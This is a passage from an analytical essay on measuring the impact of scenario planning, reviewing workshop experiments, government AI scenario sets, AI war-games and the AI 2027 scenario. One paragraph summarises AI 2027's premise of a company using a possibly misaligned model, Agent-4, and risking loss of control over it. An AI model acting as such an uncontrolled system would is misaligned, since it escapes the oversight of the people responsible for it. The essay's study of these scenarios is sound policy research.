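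They therefore focus on quality and offer a checklist for designers who want to use existing scenarios, with 11 criteria from earlier literature and 13 from six interviews and a workshop with six participants. In the workshop, one group played a public authority and the other a private transport company. The public authority group ranked the French government's scenarios second out of four sets, while the transport company group ranked them last, partly because users look for information about their own sector. The study is small, and they call for larger ones. They also assume, without having tested it, that more suitable scenarios will have a greater effect on users. Shell's first set is a reason to be cautious about this assumption, since Wack thought it would fit most definitions of what scenarios should be.

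### A ministry that expects slow progress

Suppose the labour ministry from the earlier example is planning for a future like Slow Burn. It is about to sign a ten-year contract, at £100m a year, to retrain shop workers for office jobs. Its officials then read a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research, progress accelerates, and after three years AI can do those office jobs.

The officials might notice that their plan assumes, without saying so, that AI will improve at a steady pace and that job losses will appear in the statistics early enough for the ministry to respond. They might also start to see the amount of AI research done by AI systems, which had seemed a question for technical specialists, as a possible early warning about office work. To check for a cognitive shift, an evaluator could ask the officials what the plan depends on before they read the scenario and again six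 months later. If they had simply become certain that rapid automation was coming, they would have replaced one untested assumption with another.

Next, the officials look for a more flexible contract. The training company offers two-year contracts at £110m a year. If the training became useless after the third year, the ministry could stop at the end of the fourth. The total cost would be as follows.

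| | Slow progress | Training useless after three years |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-year contract | £1,000m | £1,000m |
| Two-year contracts | £1,100m | £440m |

The short contracts cost £100m more if progress is slow and save £560m if it is fast. They are a new option, but whether they are a better one depends partly on how likely rapid automation is. On average they are cheaper if its probability is above 100/660, or about 15%. The ministry only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that. Officials who refuse to give probabilities could still choose the short contracts because doing so limits their maximum regret to £100m instead of £560m. As Sarma and colleagues point out, two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they have different aims, constraints and attitudes to risk.

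Finally, the ministry has to act. It could sign the short contracts and set a date for reviewing them. It could also adopt one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest, and rethink its plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Outsiders would find this hard to measure, so the ministry would need the AI companies to report it. The RAND researchers think governments can adjust workforce policy as they observe job losses, but the scenario gave the officials reason to doubt this.

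An evaluator could trace the decision to the scenario if an earlier draft specified ten-year contracts and the minutes recorded rapid automation as the reason for shortening them. If the finance ministry had meanwhile banned all contracts longer than five years, the new contracts would be no evidence that the scenario had made a difference.

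## What do experiments show about the effects of scenarios?

Experimenters can compare people who use scenarios with similar people who don't, which helps to rule out other causes of any difference between them. Few researchers have done this. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, searched for studies of how scenarios affect people's thinking and found 748 documents. Only 16 met the review's criteria or came close enough to include, and Thomas Chermack or Philip Tetlock co-wrote about half of them.

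Most of the studies had no control group answering the same questions without scenarios. All 16 publications reported some effect, which makes Crawford suspect that journals prefer positive results. Students and professionals are also hard to compare, because the students mostly took part in laboratory sessions of a day or less, while the professionals typically spent about three months on a project at their own organisation. Any difference in their responses could be due to their experience, the setting or the time they had.

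Most of these researchers studied judgement, a few studied options, and hardly any tracked what people did afterwards. None of the studies below used scenarios of transformative AI.

### Three workshops on American freight

The most detailed evidence from working professionals is in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The researchers wrote four scenarios about US freight transport and used them in workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. The state department wanted advice on 16 real investments, such as highways and rail lines, and the port on 15. The federal agency wanted to know how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure.

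The agencies picked the participants for their knowledge. They were typically owners of haulage firms, transport executives at large companies and government planners. The head of each agency told them that the agency would use their answers in its planning for the next 30 years.

A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in an online questionnaire. At the state department and the port, experts answered whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that recommendation. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of employers similar across groups, and sent each expert a brochure describing the assigned scenario.

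On the morning of the workshop, each group watched a video of its scenario and discussed what the region would need if it came true. Every expert then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They voted by placing poker chips on a shared sheet, explained their reasons, and could change their votes after hearing the others. Then they filled in the questionnaire again.

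After lunch, all the groups met, watched the videos of every scenario and compared their votes. They discussed which investments would be useful in nearly all the futures and which would be useful only in a particular one. They then answered the questionnaire a third time. The researchers could not set up a control group because the agencies wanted to use the advice of everyone they had invited.

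### Judgements changed but average confidence didn't

Between the first questionnaire and the last, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements (69.5%) at the port and 189 of 343 (55.1%) at the state department. The researchers counted a judgement as changed if the expert switched between yes and no or only changed their level of confidence.

These percentages may include answers that would have changed anyway, and without a control group we can't tell how many. People who answer the same question twice in a week often pick a neighbouring point on the scale. The port's questionnaire would have picked up more of these small changes than the state department's, because it had seven levels of confidence instead of four.

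Average confidence at the port hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. At the state department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 after it. Some people became more confident and others less, and the changes cancelled out. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios doesn't generally raise or lower confidence.

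This is disappointing for planners who hope that scenarios will cure overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the experts remained overconfident, because nobody can yet say whether their advice for the next 30 years was right. The average also doesn't show that, in the state department's figures, recommendations in favour of an investment fell from 274 to 249 of the 343 (80% to 73%). The experts had become a little more sceptical of the investments while remaining about as sure of their opinions.

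The clearest pattern at the port appeared in the middle of the day, when the experts had worked with only one scenario. By then 288 of 404 judgements had changed. The researchers used each group's votes to classify the investments as useful, wasteful or neither in that group's scenario. Of the 62 changed judgements about useful investments, 39 (63%) had become more favourable. Of the 70 about wasteful investments, 48 (69%) had become less favourable. Changed judgements about the remaining investments became more favourable about as often as they became less favourable.

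The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for each of these results when compared with the average for all changed judgements. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The printed counts give weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.006. Comparing the two kinds of investment directly is more informative. 63% of changed judgements about useful investments rose, compared with only 31% for wasteful ones. If the judgements were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

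Random assignment also makes this result more convincing than the 69.5% figure. Experts might change an answer because they got tired or learned something from colleagues, but they would have no particular reason to change it in favor of one scenario.

However, the result is somewhat circular, because the same experts whose judgements changed had just voted on what was useful. Someone persuaded to support a rail line would give it points and then recommend it in the questionnaire. The result therefore partly shows that people gave consistent answers within a short time.

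It is also unclear whether the experts should have changed their minds. In the questionnaire, they said what the agency should do over the next 30 years, whatever happened. Each expert received a scenario at random, so it was no evidence of which future was likely. A change was justified if the scenario revealed a use for the port that the expert had overlooked, but not if it only made one future easier to imagine.

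Scenarios had less effect on people who were already sure. At the port, only 19 of the 52 judgements (37%) that experts were initially certain about changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. The figures at the state department were 36% and 56%. This is partly because someone who is certain that the answer is yes can't become any more favourable. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that experts may dismiss a scenario that conflicts with the future they already have in mind.

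A questionnaire like this can miss a cognitive shift, because an expert may support the same investment with the same confidence but for a new reason, and so give the same answers. The researchers recommend that future studies record people's reasons as well as their choices.

### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Earlier experimenters had reached opposite conclusions. In experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident, but the experiments had no control group.

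Schoemaker thought scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. A vivid scenario can therefore make them take seriously a future that overconfidence had led them to ignore.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although conflicting scenarios are supposed to remind people how uncertain the future is.

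Part of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters measured. Kuhn and Sniezek asked people for both their confidence and a range of possible values, and the two measures didn't always agree. According to Crawford, people who had read both a high and a low scenario gave wider ranges. They apparently accepted that more outcomes were possible while feeling surer of their own forecast, which is hard to defend.

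The two studies conflict even if we compare only the ranges. By Crawford's account, a single scenario made Schoemaker's students more uncertain and Kuhn and Sniezek's readers less uncertain. Schoemaker's students became less uncertain when they wrote two extreme scenarios, perhaps because they found the extremes hard to believe. The tasks were very different. Schoemaker's students had a week to think about issues from their own work or home life over the next one to five years, while Kuhn and Sniezek's subjects spent less than 45 minutes on one-paragraph scenarios about distant social trends.

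Later experiments suggest that showing people contrasting scenarios can backfire. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants made forecasts on the assumption that a particular scenario would come true. Seeing a second scenario with the opposite outlook made these forecasts more extreme in the direction of the original scenario and made people more confident in them. It should have had no effect, because it described a different future. Someone forecasting sales in a boom, for example, would predict higher sales after also reading about a slump.

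An experiment by Schnaars and Topol in 1987 suggests that any confidence people gain from reading scenarios doesn't come with more accuracy. According to Crawford's summary, students and corporate planners who read several scenarios forecast no more accurately than those who read none, and were just as surprised when they learned how wrong they had been. This counts against the common claim that people who have considered several futures will be less surprised by the one that happens.

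The effect of scenarios on confidence seems to depend on whether people read or write them, how much time they have, and how the experimenter asks the question. Planners therefore have little basis for recommending scenarios to reduce overconfidence.

### Biases and styles of decision

Researchers have better evidence that scenarios reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how someone describes the same facts. For instance, managers may approve a plan described as keeping 80% of customers but reject the same plan described as losing 20%. This bias is easy to study because the facts are identical, so an experimenter can recognise a mistake without waiting 30 years to see what happens.

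Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias. It also raised the students' own ratings of their decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Crawford, one group did a full scenario exercise, another did part of one, a third used ordinary strategic planning, and a fourth was a control. The full exercise reduced the bias more than the partial one, which may have been no better than doing nothing. Organisations that use a shortened version may therefore not get the benefits.

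The way someone introduces an exercise can bias the participants. In Crawford's own experiments, people read about an organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company, that faced either a high or a low threat, and then worked on tasks from scenario planning. Even very small differences in the information could affect their thinking in several ways. This is consistent with Meissner and Wulf, because an exercise could make people less sensitive to the wording of a later decision while they are still sensitive to the wording of its introduction.

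*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) examined whether scenario planning changes how people usually make decisions. The researchers surveyed 170 people from ten organisations before and after a series of workshops, scoring five decision-making styles from 1 to 5. The average score for intuitive decisions rose from 2.91 to 4.02, and the score for rational decisions fell from 3.78 to 2.71. Participants also reported relying more on other people's advice, putting off decisions less and making fewer snap decisions.

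These changes are very large for a survey meant to measure habits. In a comparison group of 44 people who didn't take part in scenario planning, the intuitive and rational scores barely changed. But Bodin and colleagues chose this group from people who were willing to answer both surveys, and it differed from the participants at the outset. Nearly half its members were line workers, compared with about a sixth of the participants whose jobs the researchers knew, and its rational score was already low, at 2.97. The paper also lists the lack of a control group as a limitation, although it reports results for one.

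The change is also not clearly an improvement. People score high on the rational scale if they say that they double-check their sources and decide in a logical, systematic way, so participants reported doing less of this and trusting their instincts more after the workshops. Bodin and colleagues see a move towards creative thinking. Some problems do call for that, but checking sources may matter more in other work, such as a finance ministry's.

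### Did people choose better options?

The federal agency's workshop is the best test of whether scenarios affect the options people choose. Before and after the workshop, 27 experts recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, including border crossings, ocean ports and highway corridors. This produced 351 recommendations each time. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money without saying what it was for (the most flexible).

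| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 | 176 |
| 2 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 43 | 81 |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 | 40 |

The share choosing the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and support for the third strategy nearly doubled. Phadnis and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for both changes. But their test treats the 351 answers as independent, even though only 27 people gave them. An expert who likes specific projects for highways probably likes them for ports too, so the second answer adds less information than the first.

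Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. Suppose each person gives *m* answers, every answer has variance σ², and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ. The variance of that person's average answer is then

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the answers were independent, the variance of their mean would be only σ²/*m*. The design effect is the actual variance divided by this one, which equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0. If each person gives the same answer 13 times, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 13, so 351 answers are as informative as 27 independent ones.

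The paper doesn't report ρ, but a moderate value of 0.3 would give a design effect of 1 + 12 × 0.3 = 4.6. The 351 answers would then provide about as much information as 76 independent answers. Applying this correction to the fall from 229 to 176 gives the following results.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 351 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 160 | 0.006 |
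| 0.3 | 4.6 | 76 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 50 | 0.13 |

At a ρ of 0.3, the result is no longer significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. But this correction alone is too strict, because the original test also ignored that the same people answered both times. If an expert always prefers specific projects, that raises the count both before and after the workshop, and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. The relevant variation is in the experts' changes, which usually vary less than their opinions.

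It is simpler to treat each expert as one observation. The average expert chose the least flexible strategy for 8.5 of the 13 types of infrastructure before the workshop and 6.5 after it. With 27 experts, a fall of two is significant if the standard deviation of the individual changes is less than about 5. If ρ is 0.3 and each expert's totals before and after are uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be about 5.3, which is slightly too high. A correlation of about 0.15 would bring it below 5. People's opinions a few days apart are almost certainly more correlated than that, so the shift was probably not due to chance.

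It is harder to tell whether the scenarios caused this effect. All 27 experts attended the same workshop, where one persuasive speaker could have influenced everyone, and no correction for repeated answers accounts for that. The experts read in the questionnaire that the strategies differed in flexibility. In the afternoon, the organisers led a discussion of which investments would be wasteful in some futures, which was a strong hint that committing early could be a mistake. A day's discussion of freight without scenarios might have had some of the same effect, and only a control group could show how much.

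The experts also chose from strategies that the researchers had written, so the workshop shows that their preferences changed, not that they discovered new options. The flexible choice is not always better, as the labour ministry's short contracts showed. Half the recommendations after the workshop were still for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts may have wanted to start work immediately, whatever the future held, because American engineers had graded the country's roads as poor.

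A much shorter experiment did have a control group. In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) gave 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, trading off profit against environmental impact. Everyone then chose between two more concepts, but 28 of them also saw how each concept would fare in two future scenarios. After each choice, all the participants filled in a questionnaire about how they had made it.

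The scenario group's scores improved relative to the control group's on six of seven good practices, such as considering uncertainty and using clear criteria. None of the differences was statistically significant. On three of those six practices, the scenario group's scores only held steady or fell less than the control group's. The scenario group did relatively worse on examining alternatives, which is the closest of the seven to improved options. The sample was too small to show that scenarios narrow the search for options, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that they widen it. It also tested reading scenarios for a few minutes, which is very different from building them over several months.

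Two laboratory studies on related subjects compared different ways of presenting the future. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) gave people either scenarios or forecasts to use in recommending a fishery management strategy. In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner gave 64 professional planners scenarios written either as possible futures or as if the events had already happened. These comparisons can help in choosing what kind of material to use, but they can't show whether scenarios are better than no material at all.

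### Action and company performance

Most evidence about how scenarios affect action still comes from individual cases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. That same year, the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., which had more than 3,500 shops. One of UPS's four scenarios, about a deregulated global market, had reportedly convinced its managers to invest in retail locations.

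Both are good examples of motivated change, because each decision matches the content of a particular scenario. But people retell the exercises that ended well. If a credit union spent money preparing to lose a sponsor that then stayed healthy, few people would find the case interesting, even if its managers had reasoned just as carefully.

Studying many companies avoids this problem, but makes it hard to tell whether scenario planning caused the differences between them. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster, earned higher returns on capital and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to do scenario planning. A profitable company can afford a planning department, while one close to bankruptcy has more urgent expenses. Good management could also cause both the planning and the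 profits.

Researchers could learn more by recording how companies performed before they started using scenarios and comparing their later progress with that of similar companies. Secrecy and outside influences on profits would still make the effects of scenarios hard to measure. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* compares these problems with those of evaluating medical treatments and recommends borrowing research methods from medicine. For example, doctors have learned a great deal about smoking without assigning anyone to smoke.

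Researchers who study scenario planning in organisations tend to ask participants for their opinions. *Scenario planning as an organisational change agent* (Nicol, 2005) compared participants' perceptions before and after a project at a water utility. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) did the same in four organisations, asking 42 people how well their organisation noticed and responded to change. After about four months of scenario planning, average scores had moved by no more than 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 6, and none of the changes was significant.

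This null result makes the survey of decision-making styles slightly more believable. Chermack worked on both studies and the workshops used a similar method, so participants who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have said that their organisation had become more agile too. The result is weaker evidence about whether scenarios change what organisations do, because Chermack and colleagues gave the second survey at the end of the final workshop, before anyone had time to use the scenarios in a decision and see what happened.

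## What evidence of impact have AI scenario exercises produced?

Two groups alone have run nearly 80 role-playing games about advanced AI, and governments and think tanks have published several scenario sets. Most evidence of their effects comes from the organisers. It ranges from testimony that an effect occurred to documents that record what people considered or changed. A survey can provide stronger evidence by asking participants the same questions before and after an exercise, and a controlled comparison also includes similar people who did something else.

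### Scenario sets written for governments

Britain's Government Office for Science, which updated its AI scenarios in 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, states its aims unusually clearly. It wants officials to understand better what AI could become, to have more robust policy options, and to make the government better at anticipating, regulating and using AI. These aims closely match cognitive shift, improved options and motivated change.

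The office says that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is the office's own account of use, and it doesn't show that any policy changed, since a department can test a policy against five scenarios without changing it.

CFG also wrote its scenarios for policymakers, working from August 2024 to April 2025 with advice from outside experts. The team began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. It discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the final five scenarios, each with two endings.

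The funding pitch *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* claims that the scenarios have influenced thinking among officials at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments. This claim supports a request for money, and outsiders can hardly check it because it concerns what officials think.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* is better evidence because it documents a use of the scenarios. Evaluators rated more than 40 possible European policies on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios, and kept twenty. For example, they judged a unified European capital market critical if a few companies dominate AI or if the United States and China race each other, but less urgent if progress stalls.

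This shows people using scenarios to sort options rather than discover them. The long list drew on earlier research, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had already called for the unified capital market. The evaluators also gave extra weight to policies they felt confident about or placed in their personal top ten. Some of the twenty may therefore have been selected because of what the evaluators already believed.

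On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They received a background paper in advance and discussed five scenarios for 2030, which ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

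Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants who explored the stall scenario kept returning to the point that existing AI would transform national security as it spread, even if the models never improved. That could be a cognitive shift, but a summary of the discussion can't show what participants believed beforehand. The organisers' description of the scenario makes a similar point and is adapted from the background paper, so participants may have arrived with the idea.

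The link from scenario to option is easier to follow in another group, which imagined AI just short of human level. One participant worried that people would forget how to do automated work by hand, and the group's recommendations included digital archives to preserve knowledge.

The effects of such recommendations will be difficult to trace. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps intelligence officials speak freely, but makes it harder for outsiders to connect a later decision with a participant. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also ignored political feasibility when they suggested policies, because a crisis can suddenly make an unpopular policy acceptable. A recommendation could therefore go unused for years and still prove valuable.

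Some of the best-documented users of AI scenarios are other scenario writers. Convergence Analysis, the research group behind the AI Clarity scenario programme, founded an informal network where researchers met regularly to criticise one another's scenarios. CFG's team took part and also sought feedback from the *AI 2027* team. It took early ideas for its list of factors from Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post. This probably improved CFG's scenarios, but it isn't evidence of an effect on officials.

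### Role-playing games

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) devised Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which each player acts as a government, company or leader and makes decisions as AI advances. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the designers wanted to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students. They also wanted to teach these people lessons from research on AI governance and study how they think about the subject.

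*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games over four years. Its main lessons are that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to reconcile.

This testimony comes from people who have watched many games, but it describes only what happened during play. A player can race recklessly in a game without changing their opinions afterwards. The lessons also resemble what the designers set out to teach. If the rules make racing dangerous, players will keep finding it dangerous, and playing the game 43 times doesn't show that the same is true in the real world.

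AI Futures Project has run about 35 tabletop exercises to inform AI companies and policymakers about its forecasts. In each one, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the American president or the head of the leading AI company, and try to act as that person would. The group reports very positive reviews and says demand spread entirely by word of mouth. Two participants said the exercise had led them to change their career paths.

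A change of career is a more concrete sign of motivated change than anything the organisers of the other exercises report. If nobody played twice, the 35 exercises had between 280 and 490 players, so the two who changed careers are less than 1% of them. The true share may be higher, because others may have changed careers without telling the organisers. But the two may have been considering a move already, since people who spend an afternoon simulating the arrival of superintelligence tend to be interested in it. The good reviews are weaker evidence, as Shell's planners learned after their well-received meetings in 1972.

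### Testing a policy by writing a story

In October 2025, AI Futures Project named its policy test *scenario scrutiny*. The test is to write a plausible story in which a policy helps, asking at every step what happens next and whether anyone in the story has a reason to act differently.

One of the group's examples is a hypothetical 2026 US liability law that makes AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, even if the companies were careful. The law sounds like a good way to make companies cautious, so the writer adds it to the world of *AI 2027* and works through what happens.

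AI 2027 describes a company, OpenBrain, that by 2027 is using a model called Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty-fold, without being sure the model is aligned. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up the lead. At fifty times the normal speed, two months of work equal about 100 months of ordinary research, so the company has a very strong reason to continue.

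The law does little to change that. It doesn't slow DeepCent down, and if OpenBrain loses control of a superintelligence, there may be no court left to award damages. The story is therefore unconvincing at the point where the law was supposed to make the company stop.

A supporter of the law can reply that a different future is more likely, such as one in which criminals misuse AI and the courts still function. They can also reply that the law is only a modest measure, which would prevent some risky product launches before 2027. The group accepts both replies, but asks people who make the second to consider how likely the law is to matter and how much they had to adjust the story to make it matter. The supporter could also combine the law with something that addresses the race, such as an agreement with China.

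The group's own writing provides some evidence that the method works. In its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While drafting, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and says this changed its real policy priorities.

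The writers' account is useful because it specifies what they planned before and after. But it is self-reported, and an arms-control expert might have noticed the same gap by reading a one-page summary.

Writers who test their own plans can also miss things. When AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, one reader objected that it left out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. Another reader, commenting on the original proposal, thought that asking whether everyone is following their incentives works badly for leaders who act on ego or whim. AI Futures Project recommends outside reviewers and doesn't treat passing the test as sufficient. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which is reasonable to require but not enough by itself to justify awarding the contract.

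### Who acted on *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* has reached far more people than any workshop could. AI Futures Project counted about a million visitors to its website, and Rodriguez and Cox, who made a podcast episode about its sequel, say that millions have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo about it at length for the *New York Times*. But reach is a poor measure of impact, because visitors may leave after one paragraph and readers may reject the argument.

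Vance's case shows how hard it is to judge a scenario's effect on one person. He has publicly discussed a pause in AI development, and although he did not dismiss the idea, he worried that it would help China. Some people took this as proof that *AI 2027* had failed, since Vance still saw AI as a race. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, after American policymakers had treated China as the main rival for more than a decade. Both readings require guessing what Vance would have said if he had not read the scenario.

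An official decision would count as motivated change only if documents linked it to *AI 2027*. Some much smaller decisions are easier to trace. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave AI Futures Project what he called a token donation and explained why on its funding page. He expected AI to advance substantially more slowly than in the scenario, but the scenario had made his thinking more concrete and him more aware of questions such as whether an AI system would try to align its successor.

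Nanda's comment is good testimony of a cognitive shift because he names what the forecast led him to consider, even though he disagreed with it. But the comment is hardly representative, since he already worked on the subject and people who disliked *AI 2027* had little reason to comment on a page that asked for donations.

A citation does not necessarily show that a scenario had influence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list *AI 2027* among their examples of AI scenarios, but their workshop took place before *AI 2027* was published.

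### Do texts about future AI change beliefs?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no effect. To check that their survey could detect a change, they also gave some people extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One extract compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

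The researchers assigned the texts at random and asked everyone, before and after reading, about loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, responsibility for harm and AI's overall effect on society. Views changed substantially among the 97 people who read the warnings and passed a comprehension test. These readers also described AI in more human terms in a writing task, which is harder to explain as an attempt to give the expected answers. But they answered the second questionnaire in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

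Changing only the date of a warning seems to have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers told randomly assigned groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Groups given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late ones. The finding is relevant to *AI 2027* because much of the argument about that scenario concerns its date. However, participants read only a short summary of expert predictions, whereas *AI 2027* describes month by month how such AI might arrive.

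*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments comparing different kinds of story, one with 1,007 people on science funding and one with 894 on satellite security. Neither topic was AI. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a particular policy future. Others read an expert's short story on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated. The researchers measured how close the risk felt to each person.

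| Comparison, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story minus expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Personal story minus unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expert's story minus unrelated writing (by subtraction) | 0.44 | 0.52 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of an expert's story felt closer to the risk than 67% to 70% of the people who wrote about something else. Writing a personal story had nearly twice the effect of reading one. This gives some support to planners who want users to build scenarios rather than only read them. However, the stories people wrote were also about themselves, which may explain much of the difference. A risk can also feel close without seeming more likely, and the measure doesn't cover the options people consider or the actions they take.

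*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is more directly about AI but harder to interpret. It reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably not typical, and a talk with audience questions is not a scenario exercise.

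### The evidence for each criterion

The table below sorts the evidence by impact criterion. A blank cell means the question is open, not a sign of failure. The last four rows contain the survey and the controlled comparisons, none of which tested an AI scenario exercise. The document trails are the firmest evidence about the exercises themselves, but they record only what people recommended, not what they would have recommended without the scenarios.

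| | Cognitive shift | Improved options | Motivated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI scenarios | | Testimony: departments tested policies | |
| CFG's scenarios | Testimony: claim in a funding pitch | Document trail: 20 policies chosen from more than 40 | |
| Ottawa workshop | Testimony: summary of the discussion | Document trail: published recommendations | |
| AI Clarity | Testimony: scenario writers criticised each other's work | | |
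| Intelligence Rising | Testimony: facilitators' account of play | | |
| AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises | | | Testimony: two changes of career path |
| Scenario scrutiny | | Testimony: writers added a way to check compliance | |
| *AI 2027* | Testimony: readers' comments | | Testimony: small donations |
| Articles about AI risks | Controlled comparison: views changed | | |
| Early and late dates for AI | Controlled comparison: no significant difference in alarm | | |
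| Stories about other policy risks | Controlled comparison: risks felt closer | | |
| Harvard talk | Survey: before and after, attendees only | | |

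## Can a scenario have impact and still mislead?

A scenario can change what people think and do by giving them a false idea of the future. An evaluator who relies on impact criteria may not notice, because the criteria concern whether users changed, and it can be hard to tell whether a change was for better or worse.

The labour ministry was choosing between one ten-year training contract and a series of two-year contracts. The short contracts are cheaper on average if the chance of rapid automation is above about 15%. Suppose the best available estimate is 10%, but a gripping story about rapid automation convinces the officials that it is 25%. They sign the short contracts, expecting them to cost £935m on average instead of £1,000m for the ten-year contract. The story has led them to question an assumption, find a new option and act on it, but if the 10% estimate is sound, the short contracts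 cost £1,034m on average, which leaves the ministry £34m worse off.

Participants usually judge for themselves whether "improved options" are improvements, using the beliefs they took from the scenario. So planners can't rule out misleading scenarios by replying that the options have to be improvements. These officials would honestly report that the short contracts were better. Published cases rarely correct for this. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticizes the literature for being full of apparent success stories, which reveal nothing about the method's limitations.

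### Why a story can seem likelier than it is

Planners want their scenarios to be vivid. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (Bishop et al., 2007) says a good scenario "grabs us by the collar" and makes us ask whether we are ready for it. Each added detail can make a scenario easier to believe, even though it makes the whole story less likely to come true.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters and planners how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave the higher average probability, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so they found the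 break easier to imagine.

Readers could make the same mistake about AI. Someone may dismiss the idea that AI will cause a week-long power cut in a European country by 2030, then find it believable that criminals will steal a model, use it to find a flaw in the grid's software and cause one. The theft is only one way the power cut could happen.

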